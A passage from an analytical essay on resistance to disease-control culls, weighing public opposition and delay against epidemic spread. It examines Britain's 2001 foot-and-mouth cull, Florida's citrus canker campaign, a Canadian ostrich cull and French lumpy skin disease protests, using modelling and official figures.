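On Wednesday the calf was on the front pages, and callers protested to the prime minister's office. That evening the office announced that the policy would change. The agriculture minister, Nick Brown, gave Parliament the details the next day (Hansard, 2001). Officials would still kill every susceptible animal on farms they classed as dangerous contacts, and pigs and sheep on other farms next to an infected one. They could spare the cattle on those other farms if a local vet judged the precautions against infection adequate, and vets would then inspect them regularly. Brown also promised special arrangements for rare breeds of sheep and for hefted flocks, which know their own stretch of open hill and are hard to replace.

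Tim Yeo, the opposition's agriculture spokesman, said that the government had defended the contiguous cull earlier that week, then dropped it when the prime minister's media advisers saw pictures of Phoenix. Brown replied that the decision was based on scientific advice and did not relax the policy. The order of events partly tests these claims.

| Date in 2001 | The epidemic | The calf and the policy |
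|---|---|---|
| Week to 1 April | 43 new cases a day on average, the peak | Contiguous cull begins on 27 March |
| Week to 22 April | 16 a day | Officials kill the Boards' herd, about 18 April |
| 23 April | | The calf turns up alive |
| 25 April | | Front pages; prime minister's office announces the change |
| 26 April | 3 new cases, the fewest since 24 February | Brown explains the change to Parliament |
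| Week to 29 April | 11 a day | |

The daily averages come from Brown's statement and his next one, on 3 May, both in Hansard (2001). The count for 26 April comes from BBC News' *Calf's plight 'did not change policy'* (2001).

Cases had been falling for three weeks before anyone found the calf, so she can't be why ministers thought a change was safe. Some of the preparation also seems to have begun before she was found. The ministry had already published guidance, agreed with the veterinary profession, on how farmers could protect their animals. Jim Scudamore, the chief veterinary officer, said the ministry had reached its view after several weeks of discussions with veterinary experts.

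The most likely explanation for the timing of the announcement is that officials were already preparing to relax the cull and the publicity brought it forward. The falling number of cases does not explain why it came that evening. The ministry had just insisted that the calf must die, the prime minister's office told the press before the minister told Parliament, and the new arrangements for rare breeds weren't ready. A general election was also expected on 7 June. The best evidence would be a dated copy of the formal scientific advice, which Yeo asked Brown to publish.

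Less famous refusals probably mattered more. Driver (2001), in *Relaxation 'to get farmers to help'*, reported that David King, the government's chief scientist, indicated that farmers' resistance had delayed the eradication campaign. King said he hoped that relaxing the cull would win their co-operation. He added that this would not necessarily mean fewer animals killed, because teams could concentrate on the farms that posed a real risk. Officials made this concession to resistance so that the rest of the cull would go faster.

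Whether it did so is hard to tell. The average fell again the following week, but most of those farms would have caught the virus before the rule changed. More than 500 of the epidemic's 2,026 infected farms were still to come, and the last case was five months away. The best evidence that the concession did little harm is *Evaluation of the application of veterinary judgement in the pre-emptive cull* (Wingfield, Wroth and colleagues, 2004), which analysed how vets used their new discretion in Cumbria between May and September. It found that vets had used risk assessments to identify and remove groups of animals at risk of direct infection.

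Political pressure also worked against owners of healthy herds. Brown told Parliament that the government accepted the case for vaccinating cattle in north Cumbria and possibly Devon, but only if a substantial majority of farmers, along with vets, the food industry and consumers, supported it. The plan lapsed without that support. In Yeo's account, the president of the National Farmers' Union had said no. The union, which had spoken up for Phoenix, thus helped to block one of the main alternatives to slaughter.

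### Florida's crews and their critics

Florida's campaign reached far more households than Britain's. At its height, crews were felling about 5,000 trees a day across 2,000 properties (Vogel 2001, *The Last Great Canker War?*). Many of the trees marked a birth or an anniversary. Others were a link to a dead parent or spouse, or had come from a family's home in Cuba. Owners would have resented losing them however politely the crews behaved.

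The crews often made matters worse. They damaged fences and sprinklers, and some could not talk to householders because one side spoke Spanish and the other English. They even took picked fruit from people's kitchen counters, which may have made sense as disease control but made the campaign look like a raid on people's homes.

For a time officials also handed out a brochure denying that the campaign was meant to protect the citrus industry. Vogel calls this denial dubious, and it is hard to see what else the campaign was for, since canker mainly costs growers and packers money. The department could have argued openly that the industry was worth protecting and that householders deserved payment for their part in protecting it. Instead, the brochure gave householders a reason to doubt everything else the department told them, including its diagnoses and measurements.

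At least ten cities in south Florida joined the opposition, along with Broward and Miami-Dade counties. They filed lawsuits, and their support meant that householders no longer had to organise or pay for their own resistance. Local politicians had little reason to side with the state, because the people losing trees were their voters and most commercial groves were elsewhere.

Craig Meyer, the state's assistant agriculture commissioner, said there were too many complaints but that the number was not significant "in the big picture". He thought the main problem was that people didn't like crews removing trees. He was probably right that better manners would not have won over most opponents. But homeowners were not the only people with grievances. Lime growers in Miami-Dade, whose groves the state was clearing under the 1,900-foot rule, learned through a public-records request that officials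 had spared some orange and grapefruit groves further north. They were furious, although the rule was meant to protect their industry.

Distrust could also outlast the canker campaign and make a later one harder. Andrew Meyers, a lawyer for Broward County, spoke of "a real loss of trust and faith". At a meeting in December 2000, growers worried that the public would no longer accept aerial spraying of insecticide if the Mediterranean fruit fly, a more serious pest than canker, reached a Florida city.

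### The gathering at the ostrich farm

Legal appeals in Canada left the healthy-looking flock at Universal Ostrich Farms under a cull order for ten months, and in that time the farm became a political cause. Joshua Langston, Shawn Harmon and Janice Graham, academics writing in the Canadian public affairs magazine Policy Options, describe the supporters as a mixture of fringe online media, people who distrusted science and government, and activists from the Covid pandemic. Supporters included Tamara Lich, who had helped lead the 2022 convoy of lorry drivers that occupied central Ottawa in protest against pandemic rules, and Maxime Bernier, leader of the People's Party of Canada. Some supporters picketed the farm and threatened violence against officials. The three academics strongly support the cull, so they are describing their opponents, and some people may have come simply to save the birds.

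The pandemic groups saw the cull order as another example of officials overriding ordinary people in the name of public health. This widened the dispute far beyond poultry farming and brought in supporters who had no birds at risk. It also made compromise less likely, because a deal that satisfied the owners would not have resolved a general complaint about government power.

Senior American officials also intervened. In May 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the heads of two federal health agencies asked the Canadian Food Inspection Agency to reconsider killing the whole flock, saying the surviving birds would be valuable to study, according to CBS News' *Canadian ostrich farm loses long legal battle to avoid cull* (2025). In July Kennedy proposed joint research. Mehmet Oz, who runs the US government's main health insurance programmes, offered to house the ostriches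 on his ranch in Florida. None had any authority in Canada, and the United States itself kills every bird on an infected poultry farm, but their support made the owners' scientific claims look more respectable.

The agency did not back down. In September, police escorted its staff onto the farm, and the agency took control of the pens. After the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, officials went ahead with the cull without saying how they would kill the birds, but viewers could hear gunfire on a live video stream from the Facebook page of Katie Pasitney, the farm's spokeswoman.

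Publicity may have achieved less in Canada than in Britain because the Canadian agency needed little co-operation. British officials had to enter thousands of farms, and each farmer who followed the Boards' example would have slowed them further. The Canadian agency had to enter only one farm, which it could do with enough police.

### France's cattle protests

French farmers resisted the slaughter of herds infected with lumpy skin disease, even though the policy spared neighbouring herds. The disease, a viral infection of cattle spread by biting flies, causes fever and skin nodules, cuts milk production and kills about one in ten infected animals. It does not infect people. When it reached France in June 2025, European Union law required officials to kill every animal in an infected herd, including those that looked well. Officials also restricted cattle movements and vaccinated all cattle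 within 50 kilometres of an outbreak.

Opposition to killing whole herds came from two farm unions, the Coordination rurale and the Confédération paysanne, which usually disagree about farm policy. They wanted officials to vaccinate widely and kill only the infected animals. Berthet, Jacquemet and colleagues (2026), in *Crise de la dermatose nodulaire contagieuse*, a report by four members of the French Senate, describe the two largest confrontations:

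- On 2 December 2025, about 400 protesters gathered at Pouilley-Français, in eastern France, to stop the killing of a vaccinated herd. The state sent 377 gendarmes, the military police who cover rural France. They used tear gas and rubber-bullet launchers when tractors drove at them.
- From 11 to 13 December, protesters blocked the road to a farm at Bordes-sur-Arize, near the Pyrenees, with felled trees and burning barricades. At the peak there were 500 protesters and 490 gendarmes. Some protesters threw petrol bombs, and four people suffered minor injuries.

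On 12 December there were 32 road blockades and similar actions in 24 of the country's administrative departments, involving 2,000 farmers and 320 farm vehicles. Much of the anger was directed at vets. Protesters insulted them and threw mud and stones at them, while people online published their addresses and threatened to kill them. The vets said most of this abuse came from outsiders, not from the farmers whose cattle they had come to kill.

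The government made its concessions within days. On 9 December the agriculture ministry reaffirmed its aim of eradication. On 12 December, during the stand-off at Bordes-sur-Arize, the minister, Annie Genevard, announced a much larger vaccination zone in the south-west, intended to cover 750,000 cattle in four weeks. Three days later, as 200 local mayors called for a study of a different approach, she set up a group of scientists to examine killing only the animals that tested positive and retesting the rest of the herd every week. On 19 December the government announced a €22 million fund for uninfected farms that had lost money because of the restrictions.

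The French government did not stop killing whole herds. The scientific group reported on 23 December that the rule could not be changed on existing evidence, but recommended more work on areas where vaccination had already produced immunity. French Ministry of Agriculture's *DNC : Annie Genevard, ministre de l'agriculture, confie au CIRAD une analyse* (2025), a press release issued the same day, announced that CIRAD, a French research institute, would do that work. In 2001 British officials had spared some animals they would previously have killed, whereas French officials responded to protesters with more vaccination, which also reduced the spread of disease.

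As with Phoenix, ministers had another reason to act, although the timing makes the protests look decisive. The disease had been spreading through the south-west since October, and wider vaccination was a sensible response. Governments had been reluctant to vaccinate more widely because cattle from vaccinated areas face restrictions on sale. The protests probably made ministers readier to accept those restrictions. By 26 January 2026, vets had vaccinated 96 per cent of the cattle in the ten departments concerned, and inspectors had found no new outbreak since 3 January.

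### What makes resistance strong

By the time Phoenix became famous, Britain had slaughtered more than two million animals to control the disease. Newspapers had already carried stories about healthy lambs, but none had the same effect. Readers knew Phoenix's name, had seen her photograph and knew that her mother was dead. People respond more strongly to one known individual than to many unknown ones, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. The people a cull protects are harder to picture, because farmers whose herds never caught the disease can't know whether the cull saved them.

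Owners can also see that their animals look well, but they have to trust officials about the danger. "They are healthy," Pasitney said of the ostriches in her appeal to the Supreme Court. In France, between 40 and 50 per cent of cattle infected with lumpy skin disease show no symptoms, and no test reliably finds the virus in them. Officials therefore had good grounds for killing animals that looked well, but could not prove to an owner that a particular animal was infected. In Britain, officials took no blood samples before slaughtering herds on neighbouring farms, so those farmers never learned whether their own animals had been infected. Testing some animals after slaughter would have shown farmers how often the officials were right.

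Resistance is stronger still when somebody else gets the benefit. A Miami householder gained almost nothing from the grapefruit export market, whereas British livestock farmers were protecting their own industry, and some, like Richardson, accepted the loss for that reason. But the French protests show that owners in the affected industry can resist just as fiercely, even when the disease is already in their own herd. The national benefit was real, but it was spread across the whole cattle trade, while the farmer at Bordes-sur-Arize lost everything at once.

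Officials damaged their credibility by claiming too much. On 11 March 2001 Brown said on television that he was "absolutely certain" foot-and-mouth was under control. By then officials had confirmed 164 cases, and over 40,000 carcasses lay rotting in Cumbria. The next day the ministry's scientists tentatively predicted 1,000 to 2,000 cases in total. The official review, the Lessons to be Learned Inquiry's *Foot and Mouth Disease 2001*, concludes that Brown's comments contributed to a loss of trust in rural areas. A speaker at one of the inquiry's public meetings said people had felt insulted and become cynical about everything the government told them. Florida made a similar mistake in early 2001, when Meyer said the state was five weeks and 80,000 trees from finishing.

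False claims filled some of the gap. Journalists told the British inquiry that they had looked into more than thirty theories about the epidemic's origin, including one that virus had gone missing from a government laboratory. The inquiry investigated some of them and found nothing to support them. In France, people claimed online that antibiotics could cure lumpy skin disease, which is caused by a virus, and that 70 vets had lost their licences for refusing to kill herds. The official in charge of the department denied the claim about the vets.

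Berthet and the other senators put much of the blame for the anger on poor communication. Alternative plans had circulated for five months before the government asked scientists to assess them, and the senators think an earlier answer would have calmed people. They interviewed 141 people, but most of the groups they heard from supported killing whole herds, and supporters of a policy tend to think its opponents have misunderstood it. The opponents also had a serious scientific argument. In 2016 the European Food Safety Authority, the EU's advisory body on food and animal disease, used a mathematical model to show that killing only sick animals could work as well as killing whole herds if vaccination was thorough. The senators reply that the model relied on data from Greece and Bulgaria, which had killed whole herds anyway and have far fewer cattle. That weakens the argument, though vaccination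 in south-western France soon became very thorough as well.

Differences within countries suggest that a policy's content explains only part of the resistance to it. In Savoie, the Alpine department where the French outbreak began, only one cull needed a mobile police unit. In the south-west, under much the same rules, about thirty culls needed a police escort. By then the unions had organised, and protesters from outside farming had joined in. Scotland also fared better than much of England in 2001. The Lessons to be Learned Inquiry praises Scotland's rehearsed plans, short chains of command and local decision-making, and farmers in the south-west of Scotland largely accepted the cull.

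### The case against exemptions

Officials who refuse exemptions usually argue that they can't separate safe animals from dangerous ones. In the ostrich case, Langston, Harmon and Graham add that laboratory tests found the farm's strain was new and killed mice at low doses. A related strain had infected a person in Ohio. The owners had also lost much of their claim to be trusted with a quarantine by not reporting the first deaths, which officials learned about from an anonymous tip, and by leaving carcasses in the pens, where wild animals scavenged them.

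Trade gives officials another reason to refuse exceptions. Canada has agreed with its trading partners to follow international rules for bird flu, and an importing country is more likely to keep trading after an outbreak on one farm if it trusts the exporter to apply those rules every time. Trade would also have made the French protesters' full plan expensive. Vaccinating every cow in mainland France would have cost about €346 million, and the agriculture ministry estimated that the loss of disease-free status would then cost between €5 billion and €10 billion a year.

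Exemptions can also be unfair to people who have already complied. If a farmer with a photogenic calf or 400 supporters keeps the herd, the neighbour who gave up his own without protest has reason to feel cheated, and the next owner has reason to refuse. Florida's lime growers reacted this way when officials spared some groves. Berthet and colleagues fear a worse response, in which farmers who think a rule is illegitimate stop reporting sick animals or move them secretly. They believe illegal movements had already helped spread lumpy skin disease.

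This is a strong argument against rewarding the loudest owners, but a weaker one against exemptions open to any owner who meets the conditions. EU law already provides for rare breeds and animals of high genetic value, under strict conditions. Canada's agency considered a claim that the ostriches were genetically rare, but rejected it because the owners had not produced enough evidence. Publicity may have hastened the British rule of April 2001, but that rule also applied generally, to every farm in England with cattle and adequate precautions.

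Whether such a rule is safe depends on the disease. Cattle show obvious signs of foot-and-mouth, so regular inspections had a good chance of catching an infection the vets had missed. Infected sheep often look well, so Brown's refusal to extend the rule to them made sense. Signs of lumpy skin disease can take 28 days to appear, and nearly half of infected cattle never show any. If French officials had spared cattle on the same terms, some infected herds would probably have passed inspection while flies carried the virus to nearby farms.

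## How delay and missed hosts let an infection spread

Resistance helps an infection spread in two ways. A lawsuit or a long argument at the gate lengthens the notice period, the time between detecting a case and removing the hosts around it. Infected hosts keep infecting others during that time. If officials never overcome a refusal, some hosts are left uninspected or unremoved, and any that are infected can spread the disease after the crews have left.

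### What a longer notice period costs

The canker model of Cunniffe and colleagues can be used to estimate how fast infection multiplies while crews wait. In the model, a newly infected tree takes ten days on average to become infectious, which is a rate of γ = 0.1 per day. Each infectious tree then infects β = 0.03 others per day, as long as its neighbours are healthy. Let E be the number of trees that have the infection but cannot yet pass it on, and I the number that can. Early in an outbreak, before anyone fells a tree,

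dE/dt = βI − γE

dI/dt = γE

Both numbers soon grow at the same daily rate λ, which satisfies λ² + γλ − βγ = 0. With these values λ is about 0.024, so the infection doubles roughly every 29 days. The number of infected trees multiplies by 4.3 over a 60-day notice period and by 18 over 120 days. If β is 0.036 per day, the faster infection rate that earlier researchers estimated for Miami, the number multiplies by 5.4 in 60 days.

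These figures are upper bounds for steady local spread, because infected trees cluster. If trees were evenly spread, about 59 per cent of the infections from one tree would fall within 40 metres of it, but at the model's density only two or three other trees stand that close. An infectious tree soon runs out of healthy neighbours, and the diseased patch then grows mainly at its edge. If the edge advances at a steady speed, the infected area grows with the square of time, so a patch that took 100 days to form would be 2.6 times as large after another 60 days and 4.8 times as large after another 120.

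Britain's foot-and-mouth epidemic slowed in a similar way. Shanafelt, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK*, fitted the equation

dC/dt = r × C^p

where C is the total number of cases so far and r sets the speed. If p is 1, growth is exponential, and if p is 0, the number of new cases per day is constant. Using the first 20 to 30 days of data, they estimated p at about 0.6, which means the total eventually grows roughly as time to the power of 2.5. Clustering may not be the only reason, since officials had banned livestock movements and were slaughtering infected herds during those weeks.

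When a storm or a gardener carries canker to a new neighbourhood, the new patch can grow at the early rate again because it is surrounded by healthy trees. How much a 60-day wait adds to the outbreak therefore depends on how often the disease makes these long jumps.

Many of the extra infections also fall inside the circle that crews will clear anyway. The harmful ones land outside it, and officials can catch more of these by enlarging the circle. In simulations by Cunniffe and colleagues, a longer notice period increased both the best cull radius and the number of trees lost at that radius. Owners who delay felling may therefore keep their own trees for a while, but if officials widen the radius in response, more of their neighbours become bystander owners.

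### Slow surveys and late starts

Cunniffe and colleagues varied the notice period, the interval between surveys, the chance that an inspector spots a tree with symptoms, and the length of the cryptic period. Changes to the chance of detection or the cryptic period made control much worse only if they were extreme, whereas modest changes to the survey interval or the notice period had a greater effect.

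Infected trees usually stand close together, so if inspectors miss one, they may find another nearby, and crews then fell both. A longer survey interval or notice period gives every infected tree more time to spread the infection, and finding a neighbour does not make up for that delay.

Under the model's default settings, an infected tree takes 110 days on average to show symptoms. Surveys happen every 90 days, so the next one comes about 45 days later. If inspectors spot the tree, a crew fells it 60 days after that, about 215 days after infection. Florida's first injunction lasted 236 days, so a tree that couldn't be felled until it ended could have stood for more than twice as long. Cunniffe and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed 60-day delay arguably understates the problem in Florida, where legal challenges could delay felling by many months or even years.

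Starting late is especially damaging. In simulations that began with two infected trees out of 2,000, the median loss at the best culling radius was 132 trees. When 50 trees (2.5 per cent) were infected at the start, about 80 per cent of all the trees were eventually lost, even at the best radius, which hardly changed. At the early growth rate, two infected trees become 50 in about 133 days. But the researchers scattered the 50 at random, which they note is harder to control than a cluster, so four months of purely local spread would do less damage than this comparison implies.

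### Trees that nobody can reach

The model can include trees that inspectors never survey, but Cunniffe and colleagues set the fraction of such trees to zero in their main analyses. They acknowledge that this also understates Florida's difficulties, because uncooperative landowners kept inspectors away from some trees. Raising the fraction would still not fully represent refusals, because crews in the model can fell an unsurveyed tree if they find an infected one nearby, whereas an owner who locks the gate may prevent both surveying and felling.

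A fairly small number of refusals can defeat a campaign that is only just succeeding, though one with more margin can tolerate them. Suppose each case would infect two others, and crews remove 60 per cent of those before they infect any more. Each case then leads to an average of 0.8 new cases that can spread the infection, so the outbreak shrinks. If a fifth of owners refuse and crews do equally well everywhere else, they remove only 48 per cent in time. The average rises to 1.04, and the outbreak slowly grows.

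The danger also depends on how many of the remaining trees are infected. In Orange County, where 2 per cent of the felled garden trees were infected, crews who missed 50 similar trees would have left about one infected tree behind. In Miami-Dade, where the share was 38 per cent, they would have left about 19. An infected tree can remain a source for a long time. Gottwald and colleagues report that canker bacteria can live in woody stems for several years. They add that state pathologists recovered live bacteria from a lime trunk five to seven years old.

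One infected tree with no other citrus nearby is much less dangerous than a street of infected trees. Florida generally banned owners from replanting citrus until an area had been free of canker for two years, which kept new hosts away from any source that crews had missed. Scattered refusals were therefore probably a smaller problem than the court orders, which protected healthy-looking trees across whole counties. The National Research Council writes that only "a few homeowners" refused to allow removal or access, though it lists them among the reasons the programme failed.

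### Canker's spread during the court orders

The first Broward injunction protected every healthy tree, which in effect set the cull radius to zero. In the simulations, almost every tree was eventually lost at that radius. The Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services records restrictions on felling healthy trees in south Florida from November 2000 to January 2003, and a halt in Miami-Dade, Broward and Palm Beach from August 2003 to early 2004.

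The infected area around Miami grew substantially over these years, but it had also grown before them.

| Date | Infected area | What had hindered the campaign since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1995 | 14 square miles | Canker had gone unnoticed for two or three years |
| Mid-1996 | 86 square miles | A severe storm; crews cutting healthy trees back instead of removing them |
| December 1999 | Over 400 square miles | Too few staff; a pause in felling healthy trees from March 1998 |
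| March 2002 | 657 square miles | The injunction of November 2000, then the dispute over the 1,900-foot rule |

The area grew by about eight square miles a month between mid-1996 and the end of 1999, and by nine or ten a month from then until March 2002. The court orders did not cause a sudden acceleration, and more than half of the growth had happened before any of them. Defenders of the department could reply that the right comparison is with what would have happened under the 1,900-foot rule, which the state had just introduced. Canker might have retreated if crews had been free to apply it.

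Terence McElroy, the department's spokesman, told the Los Angeles Times in 2002 that the number of infected and at-risk trees in Broward and Miami-Dade had risen from as many as 80,000 in 2000 to 200,000, or two and a half times as many. If the number of infected trees alone had kept growing at the early rate, it would have multiplied about 300 times during the eight months of the first injunction. It could not have grown that fast, partly because crews were still removing trees with symptoms and had already felled most of the citrus in many infected neighbourhoods.

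McElroy's figure is also a poor measure of infection, because "at-risk" meant any tree near an infected one. At the model's density, a 1,900-foot circle contains about 527 trees, so about 230 newly found infected trees would have added 120,000 trees to the total if their circles did not overlap. The real number of new infections was probably higher, since infected trees tend to stand close together, but it could have been far below 120,000.

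Canker was also detected for the first time in at least eight counties between November 2000 and January 2003, including Orange, Lee and Brevard, compared with seven in the five years before, according to the department's county histories. Better searching explains some of these finds. In June 2000 inspectors began the sentinel tree survey, in which they picked about 144 garden trees in each square mile and checked them every 30 days. The survey found new outbreaks in Palm Beach and later in Orlando, Cocoa and the Florida Keys. The Cocoa infection was probably recent, though, because inspectors had checked two properties within a quarter of a mile of the outbreak three times in the previous year and found nothing.

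Genetic tests linked most of the outbreaks after 1997 to the Miami strain, and Gottwald and colleagues believe that most came from the infected gardens of Miami-Dade and Broward. The tests don't show when the bacterium left those counties. In September 2004 inspectors on Pine Island, in Lee County, identified a possible source of an outbreak there, a key lime tree brought from Miami-Dade or Monroe County about eight years earlier. If they were right, this infection left the south-east around 1996, long before any injunction. In De Soto County officials blamed contaminated equipment or workers for an outbreak in October 2001. An injunction could have contributed by leaving more sources of infection in Miami, but the immediate cause was poor hygiene.

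### What happened where crews could cut

The outbreaks outside the south-east are a rough comparison. Between February 2002 and July 2004, the department lifted at least twelve quarantines there, covering about 220 square miles in total. Officials could lift a quarantine only after two years without a detection. Most of these areas were commercial groves, where a single owner could agree to clear hundreds of acres, but some were residential. Around Sun City, near Tampa, crews felled 2,045 garden trees on 1,065 properties after inspectors found canker in November 1999, and officials lifted the quarantine in February 2002.

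This is good evidence that removing healthy trees around a small outbreak could work in Florida. It is weaker evidence about Miami, where the infected area was many times larger and inspectors had more properties to search. Lifting a quarantine also did not prove that canker had gone. In January 2003, ten months after officials lifted the quarantine at Duette in Manatee County, inspectors found five infected trees about a mile and a half south of an earlier find.

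Cape Coral, in Lee County, is a counterexample. No injunction protected healthy trees there in the autumn of 2003, because that August's order covered only three south-eastern counties. Inspectors still found three infected trees just outside the quarantine zone in November, according to Lawn & Landscape's *Florida officials find more canker*. The find put another 1,700 trees on 648 properties at risk of felling. Michael Barnes, who ran the programme in south-west Florida, said the disease had spread further than inspectors had detected. The department finished the felling in March 2004 and found another infected tree in April.

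### Delays of the programme's own making

The eradication programme also lost time for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. In its first year, crews often removed all the green growth from healthy trees near an infected one but left the trunks so the trees could recover. Infection stayed too high, and in late 1996 the programme began removing those trees completely. By then it was short of staff and money.

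The programme itself appears to have decided on the 1998 halt. According to the Florida Senate's *Interim Mandatory Review, Citrus Canker Exposed Trees* (2004), officials stopped felling healthy trees on 1 March 1998 so that researchers could find out whether felling them was necessary. Residents still influenced the decision, because they had been asking for new research.

The scientists and officials who reviewed the new study had rejected the 125-foot radius by December 1998, but the longer one came into use only in March 2000, a wait of about 15 months and almost twice as long as the first injunction. The state needed many more crews to apply the longer radius. The Los Angeles Times' *New Front Emerges in Florida's War on Diseased Citrus Trees* reports that the state increased the number of crews in the three south-eastern counties from 50 to 300. If 50 crews were far too few in 2000,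 they had probably been too few earlier, when the disease covered a smaller area.

The eradication work could itself spread the disease. Gottwald and colleagues found that chipping infected trees released bacteria into the air 10 to 20 feet from the machine, enough to infect wet leaves nearby, so the programme changed its procedures. Gardeners also carried the bacterium from house to house. In tests, it survived on materials such as gloves and mower blades for up to two days in the sun and three in the shade. Miami New Times' *Anatomy of a Quarantine* blames landscaping companies that did not know they had to disinfect their equipment, along with hesitant officials, inattentive legislators, lawsuits and storms.

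### Britain's missed targets

In 2001 British officials aimed to slaughter the animals on an infected farm within 24 hours of a report, and to carry out any pre-emptive culls it prompted on other farms within 48 hours. Tildesley and colleagues write that officials rarely achieved this. To estimate the effect of the delays, they simulated the 2001 epidemic as if officials had always met both targets. The table compares the average number of farms emptied in those simulations, including infected farms, with the result under the real delays.

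| Policy towards neighbouring farms | Farms emptied, with targets met | Farms saved by meeting the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Cull none | 11,894 | 1,251 |
| Cull the lowest-risk | 9,495 | 1,910 |
| Cull at random | 8,288 | 2,125 |
| Cull the highest-risk | 7,565 | 1,722 |
| Cull all | 7,468 | 1,755 |

Meeting the targets would have saved between 1,250 and 2,125 farms, depending on which neighbours officials culled. Even without culling neighbours, faster culling would have helped by giving infected farms less time to spread the virus. Resistance caused only part of the delay. Officials were short of staff, and most farmers with visibly sick animals had little reason to keep them.

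Incomplete culling had a smaller and more variable effect. The simulations with the real delays compared culling every neighbouring farm with missing 10 to 30 per cent of them, roughly what happened in 2001. Missing them emptied only 64 more farms if they were the lowest-risk ones, but almost 2,200 more if they were the highest-risk ones. Which owners refuse or win an exemption therefore matters more than how many do. The relaxation of April 2001 was risky on this measure because it let officials spare cattle, the riskier animals, though only where a vet was satisfied with the precautions.

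The same simulations suggest that speed mattered more than completeness. A prompt cull that missed 10 to 30 per cent of neighbouring farms at random emptied 8,288 farms on average, compared with 9,223 for a complete cull with the real delays. The ranges overlap widely, so the gap of about 900 farms is uncertain. Still, the result supports the government's decision to make concessions, if they persuaded other farmers to allow culling sooner.

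Culling was also least complete where the disease was worst. The control centre at Carlisle, in Cumbria, handled 891 of the 2,026 infected farms, but it consistently culled the fewest at-risk farms per infected farm of the five busiest centres. Officials never completed the cull of sheep within three kilometres of infected farms in Cumbria. This does not show that incomplete culling caused all the extra cases there, because a bad epidemic can itself make culling incomplete. A centre overwhelmed with infected farms has fewer people left to visit the neighbouring ones.

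### Do officials exaggerate the cost of delay?

Officials have a motive to blame opponents for a failed campaign. When the US Department of Agriculture ended canker eradication in 2006, Florida's agriculture commissioner, Charles Bronson, blamed "legal delays and unprecedented hurricanes" for the spread of canker beyond the 1,900-foot zone, according to The Produce News' *USDA abandons canker plan*. He did not mention the late change of radius or the shortage of crews.

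Some of the official figures are also inconsistent. Gottwald and colleagues report that only 60,000 to 80,000 of an estimated 700,000 trees in Miami-Dade and Broward were still to be felled when the injunction of November 2000 stopped the work, which implies that crews had already felled at least 620,000. But the same article gives a statewide total of nearly 600,000 garden trees in March 2002. The department's final count for the two counties is 644,312. If crews had felled 620,000 by the first injunction, they could have felled only about 24,000 more in the next five years, although McElroy said 200,000 infected or at-risk trees were standing in 2002.

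The claim that the state was weeks from finishing was plausible for the felling but not for eradication. The estimate of 700,000 was probably too high, and 80,000 may have been a fair count of the trees crews knew they had to fell. At their peak pace of 5,000 trees a day, that was about 16 days' work. But felling every known tree would not have eradicated canker. Symptoms could take months to show, so some infected trees would have been standing outside the marked circles. Officials would then have needed two years without a detection.

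A more damaging objection is that the campaign may already have been failing beyond recovery before the first injunction. According to Florida Trend, Gottwald had become convinced that canker was too widespread to eradicate even before the state adopted the 1,900-foot rule that his research supported. He told the citrus industry, which then obtained $175 million in government money to try anyway. If he was right, the lawsuits may have saved some healthy trees without changing the outcome. But this is a magazine's summary of his opinion, and officials later cleared several smaller outbreaks using the new radius. It is much less certain that they could have done the same in Miami.

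British opponents of the contiguous cull can make a similar argument from timing. Shanafelt and colleagues date the peak in daily reports of infected farms to 21 March 2001, six days before the national cull of neighbouring farms officially began. In Brown's figures, the highest weekly average came slightly later, in the week to 1 April. Even so, farms report the disease only after animals fall ill, so new infections must have peaked before reports did, when the main measures were movement bans and slaughter on infected farms. The contiguous cull can't have started the decline, but it could still have shortened the rest of the epidemic, as simulations by Tildesley and colleagues suggest.

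The comparison with outbreaks elsewhere in Florida and the simulations for both countries suggest that delay did real harm, even though officials exaggerated it. The simulations do not depend on officials' excuses. The Florida figures are too crude to show how much of the spread the court orders caused. A better test would compare the monthly number of newly infected trees per inspected property in neighbourhoods where crews could fell healthy trees and similar ones where they could not. Total quarantine area and counts of "at-risk" trees can't replace that test, because both increase when inspectors search harder or officials lengthen the radius.

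## Why Florida gave up and other campaigns did not

By the summer of 2004, Florida's officials had won most of the disputes that had slowed them down. The state's Supreme Court had upheld the 1,900-foot rule, and the legislature had created a warrant procedure that could cover thousands of gardens at once. Within two years, the federal government stopped paying for cutting down the trees, and the Florida House of Representatives voted to repeal the rule.

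### Two hurricane seasons

Three hurricanes (Charley, Frances and Jeanne) and a tropical storm crossed Florida in August and September 2004. Canker lesions begin to ooze bacteria within five minutes of getting wet, and strong winds carry the contaminated rain from tree to tree. According to Gottwald and Irey, storms were known to have carried canker as far as 35 miles, almost a hundred times Florida's cull radius.

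Growers co-operated with the search that followed. The eradication programme trained grove managers and workers to look for canker during their ordinary work, and they found more new infections than any official survey had, although each find meant destroying the citrus around it. The National Research Council reports that the 2004 storms affected 80,000 acres of commercial groves. Crews were felling 120,000 trees a week, but 32,000 of those acres were still standing on 24 October 2005, when Hurricane Wilma reached Florida with winds of 121 miles an hour. There were more trees than the crews could fell, and by then no court order was delaying them.

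### Predicting what Wilma had done

Infections spread by Wilma would take months to show, and surveying the whole state would take a year or more. The state and federal agriculture departments therefore asked Gottwald and Michael Irey, a scientist at the US Sugar Corporation, to predict how much citrus the 1,900-foot rule would now condemn. They worked in five steps:

1. They multiplied wind speed by rainfall, hour by hour, at 220 places in Florida's citrus areas. Hours with too little wind or too little rain counted as zero.
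2. They used the spread of canker after the 2004 storms to convert this index into a distance that the bacterium would travel.
3. From every infection known to have existed when Wilma struck, they drew wedges on a map in the directions the wind had blown. The wedges covered 478,302 acres of commercial citrus, 74 per cent of the state's total.
4. On the Treasure Coast, a citrus district on the Atlantic side, 25.7 per cent of the citrus inside similar wedges for 2004 had ended up within 1,900 feet of an infected tree. The same share of the statewide wedges came to 122,924 acres.
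5. The 2004 wedges had missed more than a quarter of the land that the rule later condemned, so they raised the total to 169,701 acres.

A second method, based on how the number of infections fell with distance on the Treasure Coast, gave 158,794 acres. Officials told the industry to expect between 168,000 and 220,000 acres, or 26 to 34 per cent of the state's commercial citrus.

The agreement between the two methods supports the estimate less than it seems to, because both relied on the same district's experience in 2004. Frances and Jeanne came ashore there three weeks apart, whereas Wilma crossed the state once, in about four and a half hours, so the estimate could be too high. It could also be too low, because canker was in more places by October 2005 than a year earlier. Gottwald and Irey warned that the error could be quite large, and the officials, scientists and growers who reviewed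 the figures agreed to accept an error of up to 25 per cent. Nobody later checked the prediction properly, because the survey teams lost their funding when eradication ended.

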